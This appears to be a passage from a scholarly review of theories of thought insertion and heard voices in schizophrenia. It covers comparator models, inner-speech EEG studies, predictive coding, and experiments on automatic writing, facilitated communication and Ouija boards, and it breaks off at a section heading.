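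Feinberg's candidate was *corollary discharge*, the signal that informs sensory areas of the expected results of one's own action. The mechanism is very old in evolutionary terms, and *A primer on corollary discharges* mentions it in nematodes, crickets, songbirds and humans. The nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson had called thinking our most complex motor act, and Feinberg supposed that evolution had kept the mechanism and used it in thinking too. He argued that the first-rank symptoms appear when it fails. In *Corollary Discharge, Hallucinations, and Dreaming* (2010), he writes that the brain always produces hallucinations itself, and that the fault lies in perceiving them as coming from the environment.

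Frith made a similar idea central to his 1992 book. Feinberg has complained that Frith took it without proper credit, though he acknowledges that the book cites his 1978 paper once. In Frith's version, the brain monitors intentions to think as well as intentions to move. If the forward model fails, a thought occurs without registering as intended, and the patient attributes it to someone else.

In 1999 the philosopher John Campbell defended the comparison between thinking and moving. He suggested that a comparator could keep a train of thought on course much as it keeps a moving hand on course. For example, a woman working out whether she can afford a holiday has to think about her rent and then her savings without drifting off to the weather, and an unconscious mechanism might catch any drift early.

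### Nothing comes back from a thought

When the woman reaches for her coffee, her brain can check its prediction against signals from her arm, but no such signals come back when she thinks that it is Tuesday. Vicente, in *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech*, calls this the "What is compared to what?" problem. He credits the most detailed version to Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen, who argued in 2007 that an intention to move contains a plan, which the motor system carries out in stages and can correct along the way. Having a thought does not seem to involve a plan or stages.

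Some mental acts do, however. The philosopher Joëlle Proust gives the example of trying to remember a name, where people can predict whether they will succeed and then find out whether the name comes. Vicente accepts the example but doubts that it extends to ordinary thoughts. His doubt seems right for thought insertion, since patients rarely describe inserted thoughts as the result of trying to think of something. If the objection holds, the model can still apply to some deliberate thinking, but not to the cases it was meant to explain.

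Gallagher added in 2004 that a comparator for thoughts would serve no purpose. The brain needs to tell whether the scene shifted because the eye or the world moved, but a person's thoughts all come from her own mind. He also argued that she doesn't need Campbell's mechanism to keep her thinking on course, since she can notice for herself that it has strayed. This second argument is weak, because people also notice when their hand misses the cup, and their brains still correct the movement beforehand. Monitoring thoughts might have other uses as well. *A metacognitive model of the sense of agency over thoughts* (2012) suggests that the sense of agency comes from the monitoring people rely on when they deliberately suppress a thought. Suppression doesn't require predicting the thought, because the thought is already there.

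### Intending to think

If every thought requires an intention to think it, and an intention is itself a mental act, then each intention requires an earlier one, and so on without end. Vosgerau and Newen raised this regress as an objection to the model, and Gallagher raised a related problem. An intention to think that the grass looks cool already seems to contain the thought that the grass looks cool. A conscious prediction of the thought also seems to contain it, so the person would be aware of the thought twice.

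Campbell could answer the worry about double awareness by making the prediction unconscious. An intention to think a thought also doesn't have to contain the whole thought. Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia intends to think of a city that fits a description, without yet having the city in mind.

The regress is harder to escape. A defender can stop it by denying that every mental act needs its own intention, which is plausible, since people don't intend to intend to cross the room. But then some mental acts seem to be a person's own even though no intention came before them, so the lack of an intention can't explain why "Kill God" seems to be Chris's thought.

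The same difficulty arises for stray thoughts, which Feinberg wanted the theory to cover. If the brain copies only intentions, it makes no copy for a song stuck in one's head, so the song should seem foreign. If it copies whatever process generates a thought, intended or not, the song should seem like one's own. Feinberg's version seems to need this second reading, but he would then have to answer Vicente's question of what the copy predicts and what the brain checks the prediction against.

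### From a mismatch to another person

The woman with the empty milk carton blamed the carton for the mismatch, and nothing in the size of a mismatch points to Chris.

Some defenders reply that the theory only has to explain why patients disown thoughts, and that patients infer later who is responsible. Vicente observes that many patients understand that a malfunction in their brains is the best explanation, yet the thoughts still feel as if someone had inserted them. For such patients, a later inference can't fully explain the sense that someone else is responsible. The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod proposed a "who" system that distinguishes oneself from other agents, not merely from everything that isn't oneself. Vicente thinks this could explain attribution to others, but nobody has yet shown how it would work for thoughts. Delusions of control raise the same difficulty, so it gives no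 special reason not to apply the model to thinking.

### Why only some thoughts

A broken comparator should affect everything that passes through it, yet most of a patient's thoughts still seem to be his own. The comparator might fail only occasionally, as an unreliable forward model would, but if it fails at random, inserted thoughts should be a random sample of the patient's thoughts. If 5% of his thoughts are commands, about 5% of his inserted thoughts should be commands too. If half of the inserted thoughts are commands, the failures are not random.

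Vicente describes inserted thoughts as typically bizarre, often threats or orders, and usually not in the first person. One psychiatrist who answered his questionnaire said that their content was not "like going to buy some bread". But Philipp Sterzer and his colleagues, in *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance*, describe a patient whose inserted thought was that he would now buy bananas. He attributed it to someone else in the supermarket. The Heidelberg psychiatrist Hans Gruhle also noted, early in the twentieth century, that inserted thoughts often concern harmless, everyday matters.

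Both sides rely on clinical impressions, and bizarre thoughts are easier to remember. Vicente found no study that compared inserted thoughts with ordinary ones. Researchers could test the random-failure reply by having patients record both kinds over several weeks.

Frith eventually stopped extending the model to thought. In 2005, *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* still linked both thought insertion and delusions of control to abnormalities in the forward model. By 2012 he had concluded that thoughts involve neither the movement nor the sensation that a comparator seems to need. He found it ironic that the theory could not account for thought insertion, since "it was to explain this symptom that the comparator theory was first proposed". He had also become more cautious about the model's account of movement. Patients with delusions of control move normally in everyday life,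 and he thought their automatic predictions were intact and the problem lay in their conscious experience of control.

### Words said silently

Many theorists have tried to rescue the model by applying it only to *inner speech*, or silent talking to oneself. If "Kill God" occurs to the patient in words, his brain may have issued a command to say them silently, and it can compare the result with its prediction. This monitoring would also be less puzzling, since inner speech uses much of the machinery of speaking aloud, which the brain monitors anyway.

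Vicente argues that the model can explain voices or inserted thoughts, but not both. Its defenders usually say that inner speech is faint because the brain has predicted it and so turned it down. When the prediction fails, the words keep their full strength and the patient hears a voice. But many patients experience inserted thoughts as silent words. According to the model, the brain must have predicted those words successfully, so they should not seem foreign. *Fractured Phenomenologies* suggests that voices and inserted thoughts are the same experience, which would remove the problem, but clinicians and many patients distinguish them.

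Swiney and Sousa (2014), in *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, object that the usual version makes the brain represent the sound of the words twice. A forward model for speech already produces such a representation, so if inner speech is another one, the comparator is checking a prediction against a copy of itself. They propose that inner speech is the prediction. On their account, the brain prepares to speak, predicts the sound and feel of the words, suppresses the command to the mouth and lets the prediction become conscious. Because no sound returns, the brain compares the predicted words with the words the person intended.

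On this theory, a faulty forward model may make silent words sound unusually loud, fast or voice-like, because the person experiences the prediction itself. The words also fail to match the person's intention, so they seem outside the person's control. This explains the variety of heard voices better than the older version does, and it avoids the problem that silent speech produces no sensory feedback.

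It fits thought insertion less well, as Swiney and Sousa acknowledge. Patients say that someone else produced the thought, not just that they could not control it, and nobody knows whether inserted thoughts usually sound odd. The errors Swiney and Sousa describe also affect how words sound rather than what they mean. If a man meant to say "put the kettle on" silently, the phrase might come out too loud or in a strange accent, but it is unclear why it would come out as "Kill God". If he meant to say "Kill God" and it came out in a strange accent, the thought would still have been his.

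Stray inner speech is also a problem, because it has no obvious intention for the prediction to match. Swiney and Sousa cite an estimate that inner speech makes up at most a quarter of conscious mental life. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who collects reports of everyday experience, finds that people also have thoughts without words or images. The restricted model doesn't cover these thoughts or inserted images, though Swiney and Sousa suggest the same mechanism could extend to images.

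### What the context leads one to expect

Sterzer and his colleagues drop the comparison between thoughts and actions. They start from *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own incoming signals at many levels, from sensations to abstract beliefs, and passes only the errors upwards. For a thought, the prediction comes from context, which includes earlier thoughts, surroundings and moods. The brain compares this prediction with the activity that encodes the actual thought. Because a context is not an intention, no regress arises. Stray thoughts are not a problem either, since the context that prompted them can operate unconsciously, much as in Martin and Pacherie's example of the laptop.

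How much an error matters depends on how reliable the prediction and the signal are, as with the hand and the cursor. If the prediction becomes three times as variable as the signal, the signal gets nine tenths of the weight instead of half, so the same error has nearly twice the effect. Sterzer and his colleagues propose that in schizophrenia the predictions from context are too unreliable, so an ordinary thought produces a large error and stands out as strange. The patient then explains this by supposing that somebody inserted the thought. The case of the man with the bananas fits this well. He said he was disturbed by the constant interruption of his thinking, not by the content.

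One explanation of why inserted thoughts seem to come from outside draws on experiments from the 1920s. Kurt Beringer and Wilhelm Mayer-Gross, psychiatrists at Heidelberg, gave mescaline to healthy volunteers, including psychiatrists and medical students. Mayer-Gross, who took the drug himself, came to think that inserted thoughts have "become sensory", so that people receive them as they receive perceptions. This may explain why the thoughts seem to come from outside, but not why they seem to be someone else's, since an unexpected bang also comes from outside and nobody takes it for another person's thought.

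Studies of vision provide fairly good evidence that patients with schizophrenia use context less. A patch normally seems to have less contrast when a high-contrast pattern surrounds it. Patients are less prone to this illusion, so they judge the patch more accurately. But they are not less prone to every illusion, the difference is only weakly related to the severity of their symptoms, and none of these studies was about thought insertion.

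*From Computation to the First-Person* (Humpston, Adams and colleagues, 2019) raises a further difficulty, which is that patients give too little weight to their expectations in many tasks but too much in some. One explanation is that a fault in the middle of the hierarchy weakens both the expectations sent to lower levels and the evidence sent to higher ones. That may be true, but unless researchers say beforehand which level a task measures, the theory can fit either result. A fault at every level also makes it harder to explain why the man disowned the thought about bananas but still recognised most of his others as his own.

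### Thinking as a kind of prediction

Lukitsch tries to restore a single account of thought and action by changing what a prediction does. In the standard comparator, the motor command and the prediction are separate. In the *integral forward model*, which he takes from Martin Pickering and Andy Clark, one representation serves as both. The brain predicts the feeling of the hand on the cup, and the arm moves to make the prediction come true.

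Applied to thinking, this means that predicting a thought and thinking it are the same process, so there is no earlier thought to start a regress. The process goes from vague to definite, as when a speaker begins a sentence with a rough sense of where it is going and the rest becomes clear on the way. The brain repeatedly compares that rough expectation with the thought as it takes shape. For Lukitsch, the sense of agency comes from continually reducing the error, so some error is normal. A stray thought causes a brief surprise that the mind absorbs, but an inserted thought causes an error that persists because the brain gives the error too much weight. Since prediction goes on throughout the brain rather than in one special module, a few predictions can go wrong while the rest work normally.

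This deals with the regress better than the older versions do, but it makes the error harder to understand. An arm's movement can differ from the prediction because the arm bumps into a table. If predicting a thought is already thinking it, Lukitsch needs to say what else in the mind could conflict with the prediction. Obsessions also seem to be errors that persist. The parent who keeps picturing the baby falling has not adjusted to the picture after months, yet she still regards it as hers. Lukitsch could say that the parent has come to expect it, but inserted thoughts often return to the same themes too, so patients should also come to expect them.

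He claims only to have shown that a unified account is conceptually possible. The most relevant experiment he cites, from 2021, found intentional binding for mental actions. This suggests that thinking is somewhat like moving, but Roth and colleagues found that part of binding comes from merely seeing one event cause another.

| | One side of the comparison | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Frith's original model | The thought the brain predicts | The intention to think it |
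| Usual inner-speech version | The silent words the brain predicts | The silent words that occur |
| Swiney and Sousa | The words the person intended | The predicted words, which are the inner speech |
| Sterzer and colleagues | The thoughts that the context makes likely | The thought that occurs |
| Lukitsch | A rough sense of where a thought is heading | The thought as it takes shape |

### What would count as success

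Researchers can measure how unreliable a person's predictions about their hand are without asking whose hand it is. To extend the model to thinking, they need a comparable measurement that does not depend on the patient saying a thought is alien. Sterzer and his colleagues suggest changing the context with cues, some of them too faint to notice, and testing whether this changes how people experience their own thoughts. They also suggest using a mathematical model of the results to estimate how reliable each person's predictions are.

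Whatever the measure, the mismatch would have to be larger for inserted thoughts than for the same patient's stray thoughts, and absent from obsessions. It should also occur before the patient disowns the thought, since deciding that a thought came from Chris might itself make it seem surprising.

If Frith's original theory was right that one mechanism serves both movement and thought, patients with inserted thoughts should also predict their own movements poorly. A group of patients who had many inserted thoughts but predicted their movements as well as healthy people would be strong evidence against the theory. This finding would be less of a problem for Lukitsch's account, which requires only that thought and movement work in the same way, not that they share the same parts of the brain.

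Wordless thoughts will be the hardest to test, because an experimenter can't tell when one begins or what it should have been. With inner speech, a researcher can ask someone to silently say a given syllable at a set moment and record how the brain responds to a matching sound.

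## Inner speech and heard voices

A man alone in his flat hears a woman's voice telling him that he is useless. According to the inner-speech account, his own brain is producing the words silently, as it does whenever he talks to himself. A signal normally marks inner speech as self-produced, but in his case it is missing, so he hears the words as somebody else's. This account is Feinberg's proposal restricted to thoughts in words, and the restriction has made the proposal testable in a laboratory.

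The account needs evidence that the voice consists of inner speech, that the signal fails in people who hear voices, and that its failure makes the words seem to come from another speaker. Experimenters have concentrated on the signal. The most direct evidence that voices consist of inner speech comes from much older work by Gould, whose throat microphone picked up faint, unvoiced speech when his participants reported hearing voices. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day, who describe this work, think this is unlikely to happen with every voice.

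### Measuring the response to one's own voice

Electrodes on the scalp record a dip in voltage, called the *N1*, about a tenth of a second after a sound begins. The dip is deeper for loud sounds than for soft ones. In the usual test, a person speaks into a microphone and later listens to the recording. In healthy people the N1 is smaller during speaking than during listening, as if their own voice were quieter than the recording. This reduction shrinks if the experimenter changes the pitch of the voice or delays it before the speaker hears it. Most researchers therefore attribute the reduction to corollary discharge, with the brain damping the sounds it has predicted.

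From 2001 onwards, Judith Ford and Daniel Mathalon gave versions of this test to people with schizophrenia and found that their N1 shrank less than usual when they spoke. Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, write that studies of speech aloud have consistently found this. However, *The role of the primary auditory cortex*, a 2013 review, mentions an experiment by Ford's group in which the healthy participants showed no reduction either, so there was no normal reduction to compare the patients with. Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, write that findings are mixed on whether weaker suppression goes with worse voices, and that most studies measured severity with broad symptom scales, not scales for voices.

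Ford and Mathalon also tried a silent version, in which they asked patients and healthy people to imagine remarks of the kind that voices make, such as "That was really stupid", while speech sounds played. In healthy people, the N1 to those sounds was smaller when they were imagining the remarks than when they were just listening, but in patients it was the same in both conditions. Patients who had stopped paying attention would have produced the same result, and nobody could tell whether the imagined words coincided with the sounds.

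### Saying a syllable silently

Inner speech makes no sound, so it has no N1 that researchers can measure. Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, got around this by playing a sound at the moment a person spoke silently. Participants watched a line move across a screen for nearly four seconds until it met a fixed line. At that moment they silently said "ba" or "bi", as instructed, and a man's voice in their headphones said one of the two syllables at random. In other blocks they only listened.

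The 42 healthy participants had a smaller N1 when the syllable they said silently matched the one they heard. The average reduction was 0.43 standard deviations compared with just listening, and 0.39 compared with hearing a different syllable. Silently saying a syllable that didn't match the sound made almost no difference compared with just listening (0.04). The effects are modest, and if they are normally distributed, about a third of healthy people would show no reduction, so the test can't identify an individual as abnormal.

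The comparison between matching and mismatching syllables is more convincing than the comparison with just listening, which is a different task that people may attend to differently. Someone silently saying "ba" could not know which syllable was coming, so attention and preparation must have been the same whether or not the syllables matched. In a later experiment, the reduction disappeared when the sound came a few hundred milliseconds before or after the silent syllable. The same group also reproduced the original pattern in *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram*.

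When 30 people said the syllables softly aloud, the N1 was again smaller for a matching sound than for a mismatching one (by 0.48 standard deviations). But it was smallest when they only listened, which is the opposite of the usual finding. Whitford and colleagues suggest that the sound in the headphones surprised the speakers because it was louder than their own murmur and in a stranger's voice. They also suggest that silent speech may involve no detailed prediction of how a voice will sound, which would explain why a stranger's voice did not spoil the effect in the silent test. That would also be a problem for the inner-speech account, because a signal with no information about the speaker could hardly be how a person knows that a voice is his own.

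Patel argued that the silent test might have nothing to do with inner speech. Someone told to say "ba" may come to expect to hear "ba", and that expectation might reduce the N1. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, showed 70 healthy people a syllable and asked them to remember it, without asking them to say it silently. The N1 was no smaller when they then heard that syllable, and if anything slightly larger. This is a good answer to Patel, but the syllable on the screen did not predict which one they would hear, so an expectation based on a reliable cue might still affect the N1.

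Even so, the test shows only that silent speech changes the response to a real sound, not that the brain damps silent speech itself, which the usual inner-speech account requires. Swiney and Sousa, for instance, think inner speech *is* the brain's prediction of how the words would sound. A prediction of "ba" should reduce the response to a real "ba" whether it accompanies the silent syllable or is the silent syllable, so the results fit their theory as well as they fit the usual account.

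### Patients who hear voices and patients who don't

In the 2025 study, Whitford and colleagues, now including Ford and Mathalon, gave the silent test to 99 patients with schizophrenia or related disorders and 43 healthy people in Sydney and Hong Kong. They expected patients who were hearing voices to lack the normal reduction and the other patients to resemble healthy people. The results follow, with differences in standard deviations.

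| | N1 to the matching syllable, compared with just listening | N1 to the matching syllable, compared with the mismatching one |
|---|---|---|
| 43 healthy people | Smaller (0.38) | Smaller (0.33) |
| 55 patients currently hearing voices | Larger (0.41) | Larger (0.34) |
| 44 patients not currently hearing voices | No reliable difference (0.09) | Larger (0.45) |

In people who hear voices, the matching syllable produced a larger N1 than either alternative. If the signal were simply missing, silent speech should have made no difference, so their brains must have had some information about which syllable they were saying, and it had the wrong effect. The difference also makes it unlikely that the patients were ignoring the task, since their responses would then have been the same throughout. The patients hearing voices were on higher doses of antipsychotic drugs, but dose did not correlate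 with the N1 differences.

The patients who were not hearing voices are a problem for the account. In the better-controlled comparison, between the matching and mismatching syllables, their responses were as abnormal as those of the patients who were hearing voices. The 28 who had heard voices in the past did not differ reliably from the 15 who had not, so there was no clear sign that past voices had left a lasting abnormality, although the groups were too small to rule this out. Whitford and colleagues suggest that an exaggerated response to sounds that match one's inner speech marks schizophrenia in general, and that voices appear when it becomes extreme.

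The evidence from severity does not help much. Among all the patients, those with worse voices tended to have a larger N1 to the matching syllable compared with just listening, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The correlation for the mismatching syllable was stronger (0.40), and nobody had predicted it. The difference between the two syllables was unrelated to severity. Patients with worse voices therefore seem to have responded more strongly to whatever they heard while speaking silently, whether or not it matched what they were saying. If they were failing to recognise their own words, the effect should depend on whether the syllable matched.

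### Preparing to speak

Losing a signal that damps inner speech might make that speech louder, but it is harder to see how the loss could produce a voice. To address this problem, *Impaired motor-to-sensory transformation mediates auditory hallucinations* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), from Xing Tian's group in Shanghai, proposes that the brain sends two signals to the areas that process sound. A general signal damps hearing whenever someone is about to speak, and a specific one makes the brain more sensitive to the syllable that is coming. The paper calls the general signal corollary discharge and the specific one efference copy, though most researchers use these terms differently. It suggests that in people who hear voices, the general signal is broken and the specific one is "noisy", so the specific signal activates sounds that the person was not preparing to say.

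The study compared 20 patients who heard voices, 20 patients who never had, and healthy people from an earlier experiment (19 in one task and 16 in the other). Participants prepared to say a syllable aloud. Sometimes the screen showed them the syllable in advance, and sometimes it showed only a pair of symbols, so they knew they would have to speak but not what they would say. While they prepared, they heard a syllable.

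When healthy people did not know what they would say, preparing to speak reduced their response to the sound. Neither patient group showed a reliable reduction. In the patients who heard voices, the difference from just listening (0.47 standard deviations) narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result does not rule out an effect. The other patients showed almost no difference (0.02), but they did not differ reliably from the healthy group either.

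The groups differed more clearly when they knew the syllable. Patients who had never heard voices responded more strongly to the syllable they were preparing (0.56), as healthy people do. Patients who heard voices responded more strongly to the syllables they were *not* preparing (0.72), and the effect was larger in those with more severe voices (a correlation of 0.56). Yang and colleagues built a computer model that reproduces this pattern when its general signal is weak and its specific signal spreads to the wrong syllables. They chose some of the model's settings to fit the data, so the match shows that this explanation is possible but adds little evidence that it is right.

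This result fits poorly with those from the silent test. Yang and colleagues found that a matching sound produced a larger response than usual in healthy people, while Whitford's group found a smaller one and regards a larger response as a sign of illness. The difference may be due to timing, since the Shanghai participants heard the sound while they were still preparing to speak aloud, and Whitford's participants heard it at the moment of silent speech. The groups also measured the N1 differently. Until somebody runs both tests on the same patients, the results together show only that speech affects hearing abnormally in people who hear voices.

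### From a brain response to another speaker

Even if the failure is real and makes inner speech unusually loud, loudness alone need not make a voice seem like someone else's. A person who plugs her ears hears her own voice booming and still recognizes it as hers. Whitford and colleagues suggest that a stronger response makes it harder to tell whether words come from inside or outside. That may be true, but being unsure whether you heard something is quite different from hearing a woman insult you. *The phenomenology of auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia*, a 2022 review, describes the failure as independent of a person's feeling of agency. If so, it can't by itself explain a voice that seems to be another person's.

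Results from the silent test support the same point. After each trial, patients rated how well they had imagined *themselves* producing the syllable, and those who were hearing voices averaged about 4.5 out of 5 on the matching trials. Their brains responded abnormally, yet they apparently experienced the syllable as something they had done. A defender could answer that they were following an instruction, whereas voices occur without any intention to produce them. But then the lack of an intention is part of the explanation, and stray inner speech, which is also unintended, should sound like a voice more often than it does.

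Voices also vary. Some comment on what a person is doing, some give orders, and some discuss him with each other. They can belong to people he knows, and some have an accent or seem to come from a particular corner of the room. Inner speech often has no definite pitch or loudness. The inner speech account therefore has to explain how a silent sentence acquires these features, as well as why the person no longer experiences himself as its author.

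Wilkinson and Alderson-Day mention replies to both problems. Some voices have little sound, so there is less to explain, and some inner speech has more sound than the objection assumes. Inner speech can also include other people's words. Someone rehearsing an argument with her boss may silently supply the boss's half, in something like his voice. The other reply is to give up the claim that all voices are inner speech. Whitford and colleagues think the account may fit some kinds of voice better than others, especially "audible thoughts", in which patients hear their own thoughts spoken, but they had too few patients to compare the kinds. Narrowing the claim is sensible, but audible thoughts are the voices least like another person talking.

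### Memories and expectations

*A review of functional and structural neuroimaging studies* lists intrusive memories as a competing explanation. On this view, the man hears something that a person once said to him, without recognising it as a memory. Memories of speech already contain another person's voice, so this account explains the accent and the speaker more easily than the inner-speech account does. It has more trouble with voices that comment on what is happening now. If a voice says "he's putting the kettle on" as the man does so, he can't simply be replaying an old remark. His brain might be able to put new words into a remembered voice, but that would be hard to distinguish from imagining the boss's half of an argument.

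The same review lists an overexcitable auditory cortex. Humpston and colleagues describe computer networks in which the activity for one word normally suppresses the activity for others. If researchers weaken this suppression or remove connections, the network can settle on a word without any input. Networks with connections removed have "hallucinated" single words in this way, but none of these models has yet produced the fluent speech that many patients hear.

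The other main rival attributes voices to expectations that are too strong. Perception combines what a person expects with what reaches the senses. Suppose that a man hears a faint noise that is twice as likely if somebody is whispering as if nobody is. If *p* is the probability he gave to whispering beforehand, the probability afterwards should be

2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*).

If he began at 1%, the noise should raise this only to about 2%. If he began at 50%, it becomes 67%, and he may well hear a whisper. The figures are invented, but they show how a strong expectation could make an ordinary noise sound like a voice, and like the voice of whoever he expected. Fear might contribute, because someone on the lookout for threats needs less evidence to hear one. This account is hard to reconcile with the finding, described in the previous section, that patients with schizophrenia give too little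 weight to their expectations in many tasks. It also needs an explanation of why the man expected a whisper.

The two explanations may be compatible. Whitford and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Leptourgos and Corlett that the failure of corollary discharge comes first. If the brain can't explain its own activity as self-produced, it may compensate by relying more on expectations about other causes, including other people. This would account for why patients attribute an unexplained sound to another speaker. But the patients in these experiments each took the test once, so the results can't show which abnormality came first.

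### Thoughts without sound

The N1 is a response to sound, and many patients say that their inserted thoughts are soundless. The experiments therefore do not answer Vicente's objection that the brain must have predicted such thoughts successfully. Swiney and Sousa's version avoids the objection because it holds that prediction does not damp inner speech. They proposed it partly because a single account might explain voices, inserted thoughts and delusions of control, but they worked it out only for voices.

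The "noisy" signal that Yang and colleagues describe does not easily solve this problem either. In their experiment, the signal spread from one syllable to others such as "pa" and "ga". That kind of error might turn an intended word into a similar-sounding one, but it would not explain where a thought like "Kill God" came from.

There is also little direct evidence either way. In the 2025 study, the severity of patients' delusions did not correlate with any of the N1 differences. The scale used to rate severity covers delusions in general, so it might have missed a link with thought insertion in particular. The experimenters grouped patients by whether they heard voices, so either group could have included patients with inserted thoughts.

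## Automatic writing and speech without felt authorship

Comparator theories hold that people recognise their own actions because the brain keeps a record of what they intended to do. The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer that an action is theirs, much as they infer that one billiard ball has set another moving, from what came first and whether the two events fit. If he was right, someone could write a page without feeling that they wrote it, or feel that they had said something they never said. Researchers have produced both errors in healthy people.

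### Three conditions for feeling that one did it

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, imagine someone looking at a tree on a windless day. She thinks a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, she would probably feel that she was moving it. They think people are in the same position with their own limbs. A thought about an action comes to mind, the action follows, and the person concludes that the thought caused it. On their account, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, which may or may not be connected.

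A thought must meet three conditions for people to feel that it caused their action. Under *priority*, it must come shortly before the action. Wegner and Wheatley guess that the limit is between 3 seconds, about as long as the mind stays on one thing, and 30 seconds, about as long as people remember something without repeating it. A man who absent-mindedly drives to work on his day off had no such thought, so he has little feeling of having chosen to go. Under *consistency*, the thought must match the action. Under *exclusivity*, nothing else may seem to have caused it. A woman who thinks of a branch moving just before it moves would not feel responsible if a passing lumberjack had shaken it.

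They tested priority on 51 students. Each student sat opposite an accomplice of the researchers who posed as another student, and both put their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys and stopped every half minute or so. The student also heard words, such as "swan", through headphones. On four trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the student heard 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it.

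Students rated these stops as more intended when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when they heard it earlier or afterwards. On trials where the accomplice did not interfere, hearing a word did not bring the cursor closer to the object, so the students probably weren't helping to steer it there. But the evidence is weak, because the accomplice could not always force the stop and only eight students had valid ratings for all four. On average, students also rated the forced stops as 52% intended, compared with 56% for the free ones. Two people were pushing the same board, so the students seem to have been unsure who had stopped it in either case, and hearing the word swayed their judgement.

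### Tables, pencils and spirits

Wegner's theory has its roots in Victorian attempts to explain séances. In 1852 the English physiologist William Carpenter proposed that an idea can move the muscles without the person willing it, which he called *ideomotor action*. The Chevreul pendulum, a weight on a chain, is a simple example. A person who tries to hold the chain still while expecting the weight to swing usually makes it swing without feeling that she is doing anything. Wegner and Wheatley explain the missing feeling by a lack of consistency between intention and movement, because the weight responds to the hand so confusingly that the holder can't match the two.

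In 1853 the physicist Michael Faraday tested people who believed that a table turned by itself under their hands. He put a stack of cards, loosely stuck together, between their hands and the table. If the table had moved first, it would have dragged the bottom card ahead of the others. Instead, the top cards moved ahead, so the sitters had been pushing. Faraday then added a pointer that showed them when they pushed sideways, and the table stayed still as long as they could see it. They had apparently been sincere, since they stopped once they had better evidence of what their hands were doing.

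In automatic writing, the writer sees her hand forming words but does not feel that she is writing them. In 1889 William James described a student who looked away while writing with a planchette, a small wheeled board that holds a pencil. When James pricked the writing hand, the student showed no sign of feeling it, but the hand later wrote a complaint about being pricked. James took such cases as evidence of a second consciousness.

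At Harvard in 1896, Leon Solomons and Gertrude Stein, the future novelist, offered a less exotic explanation by suggesting that people lose the feeling of writing when their attention is elsewhere. They trained themselves to write while reading a story, and with practice the writing seemed to go on by itself. Because they were their own subjects and knew what they were looking for, the result is only suggestive. The whole early literature calls for the same caution. Ganos, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* that nobody else can check whether a movement felt involuntary, which leaves plenty of room for trickery.

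Carpenter's mechanism also remains in dispute. The experiments in *Ideomotor Action* (2020) showed that people readily learn which movement has which result, but they did not show that thinking of the result then triggers the movement automatically. Wegner came to doubt that automatic writing needs a special mechanism. He thought people might produce it in the same way as ordinary writing and be mistaken only about who wrote it.

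### Answering for somebody else

In *facilitated communication*, a helper steadies the hand of a person who cannot speak, for example because of autism, while that person types. People who had never said a word seemed to write sentences and even long reports. When researchers gave the helpers and their clients different questions through separate headphones, the typed answers matched the questions the helpers had heard. The helpers were writing the messages, although hundreds of them had sincerely believed their clients were.

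Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, tried to reproduce this mistake. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements. The researchers first asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students got 82% of the easy ones right, such as whether a triangle has three sides, compared with 54% of the hard ones. A $50 prize for the most random answers made no difference in a second experiment, where students still could not keep what they knew out of their answers.

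The researchers then had 19 other students each rest two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", while an accomplice laid two fingers on top of the student's. They asked the students to sense which key the accomplice wanted to press. The accomplice heard no questions and could not have wanted to press either key. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right, and they credited the accomplice with 36% of the influence on the answers.

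In a further experiment, 66 students watched a film that either praised facilitated communication or debunked it. Students credited the partner with 41% of the influence after the favourable film and 24% after the other. The films had no effect on how many questions students got right. In all three experiments with a partner, students who gave more correct answers were no more likely to credit the partner.

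This last result bears on Stephens and Graham's suggestion that patients attribute a thought to another person because it seems intelligent. The students' answers were intelligent, but how much they credited the partner depended on what they believed about the partner. The comparison is limited because the partner was sitting beside the students and the researchers had told them to look for a message, whereas nobody had told Frith's patient to expect thoughts from Chris.

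Most of the students also thought they had influenced the answers more than the partner had. They gave a single rating after all 50 questions, so it may reflect what they concluded at the end rather than what they felt while pressing the keys. The helpers who denied any part in the typing went much further than the students, perhaps because they had training, months of practice and a client they badly wanted to help.

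### Two people and a Ouija board

On a Ouija board, two or more people rest their fingers on a pointer that slides between printed letters and the words "yes" and "no". In 2012 Hélène Gauchou and colleagues compared spoken answers to general-knowledge questions with answers given on the board. The participants wore blindfolds and believed that a partner was moving the pointer with them, though the partner had let go. When they said they were guessing, they got 50% of the questions right aloud, which is chance, and 65% right on the board. When they thought they knew the answer, they were equally accurate with both methods.

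Gauchou and colleagues concluded that the Ouija board can bring out knowledge that people don't know they have. People may also answer more freely when they think somebody else is answering, because they don't have to defend a hunch. Either way, people can give an informed answer without feeling that it is their own.

In 2018, Marc Andersen and colleagues studied how people spell out answers on a Ouija board by fitting eye trackers to enthusiasts at a paranormal conference. When participants spelled something on purpose, they tended to look at each letter before the pointer reached it. In an ordinary session they did this less often, and believers felt less control than sceptics. Participants also got better at anticipating letters as an answer grew longer, presumably because the letters already spelled, such as "BALTIM", narrowed down the rest.

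Neither member of a pair could have produced meaningful answers alone. The answers made sense only when the researchers considered both people together, since one could anticipate a letter that the other had missed. Andersen and colleagues proposed that the pointer's first moves are more or less random, and that each person's guesses about what comes next gradually turn them into a word. If so, neither person had planned the whole answer, even without noticing, so each was partly right to say that she hadn't written it.

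### Inserted thoughts by suggestion

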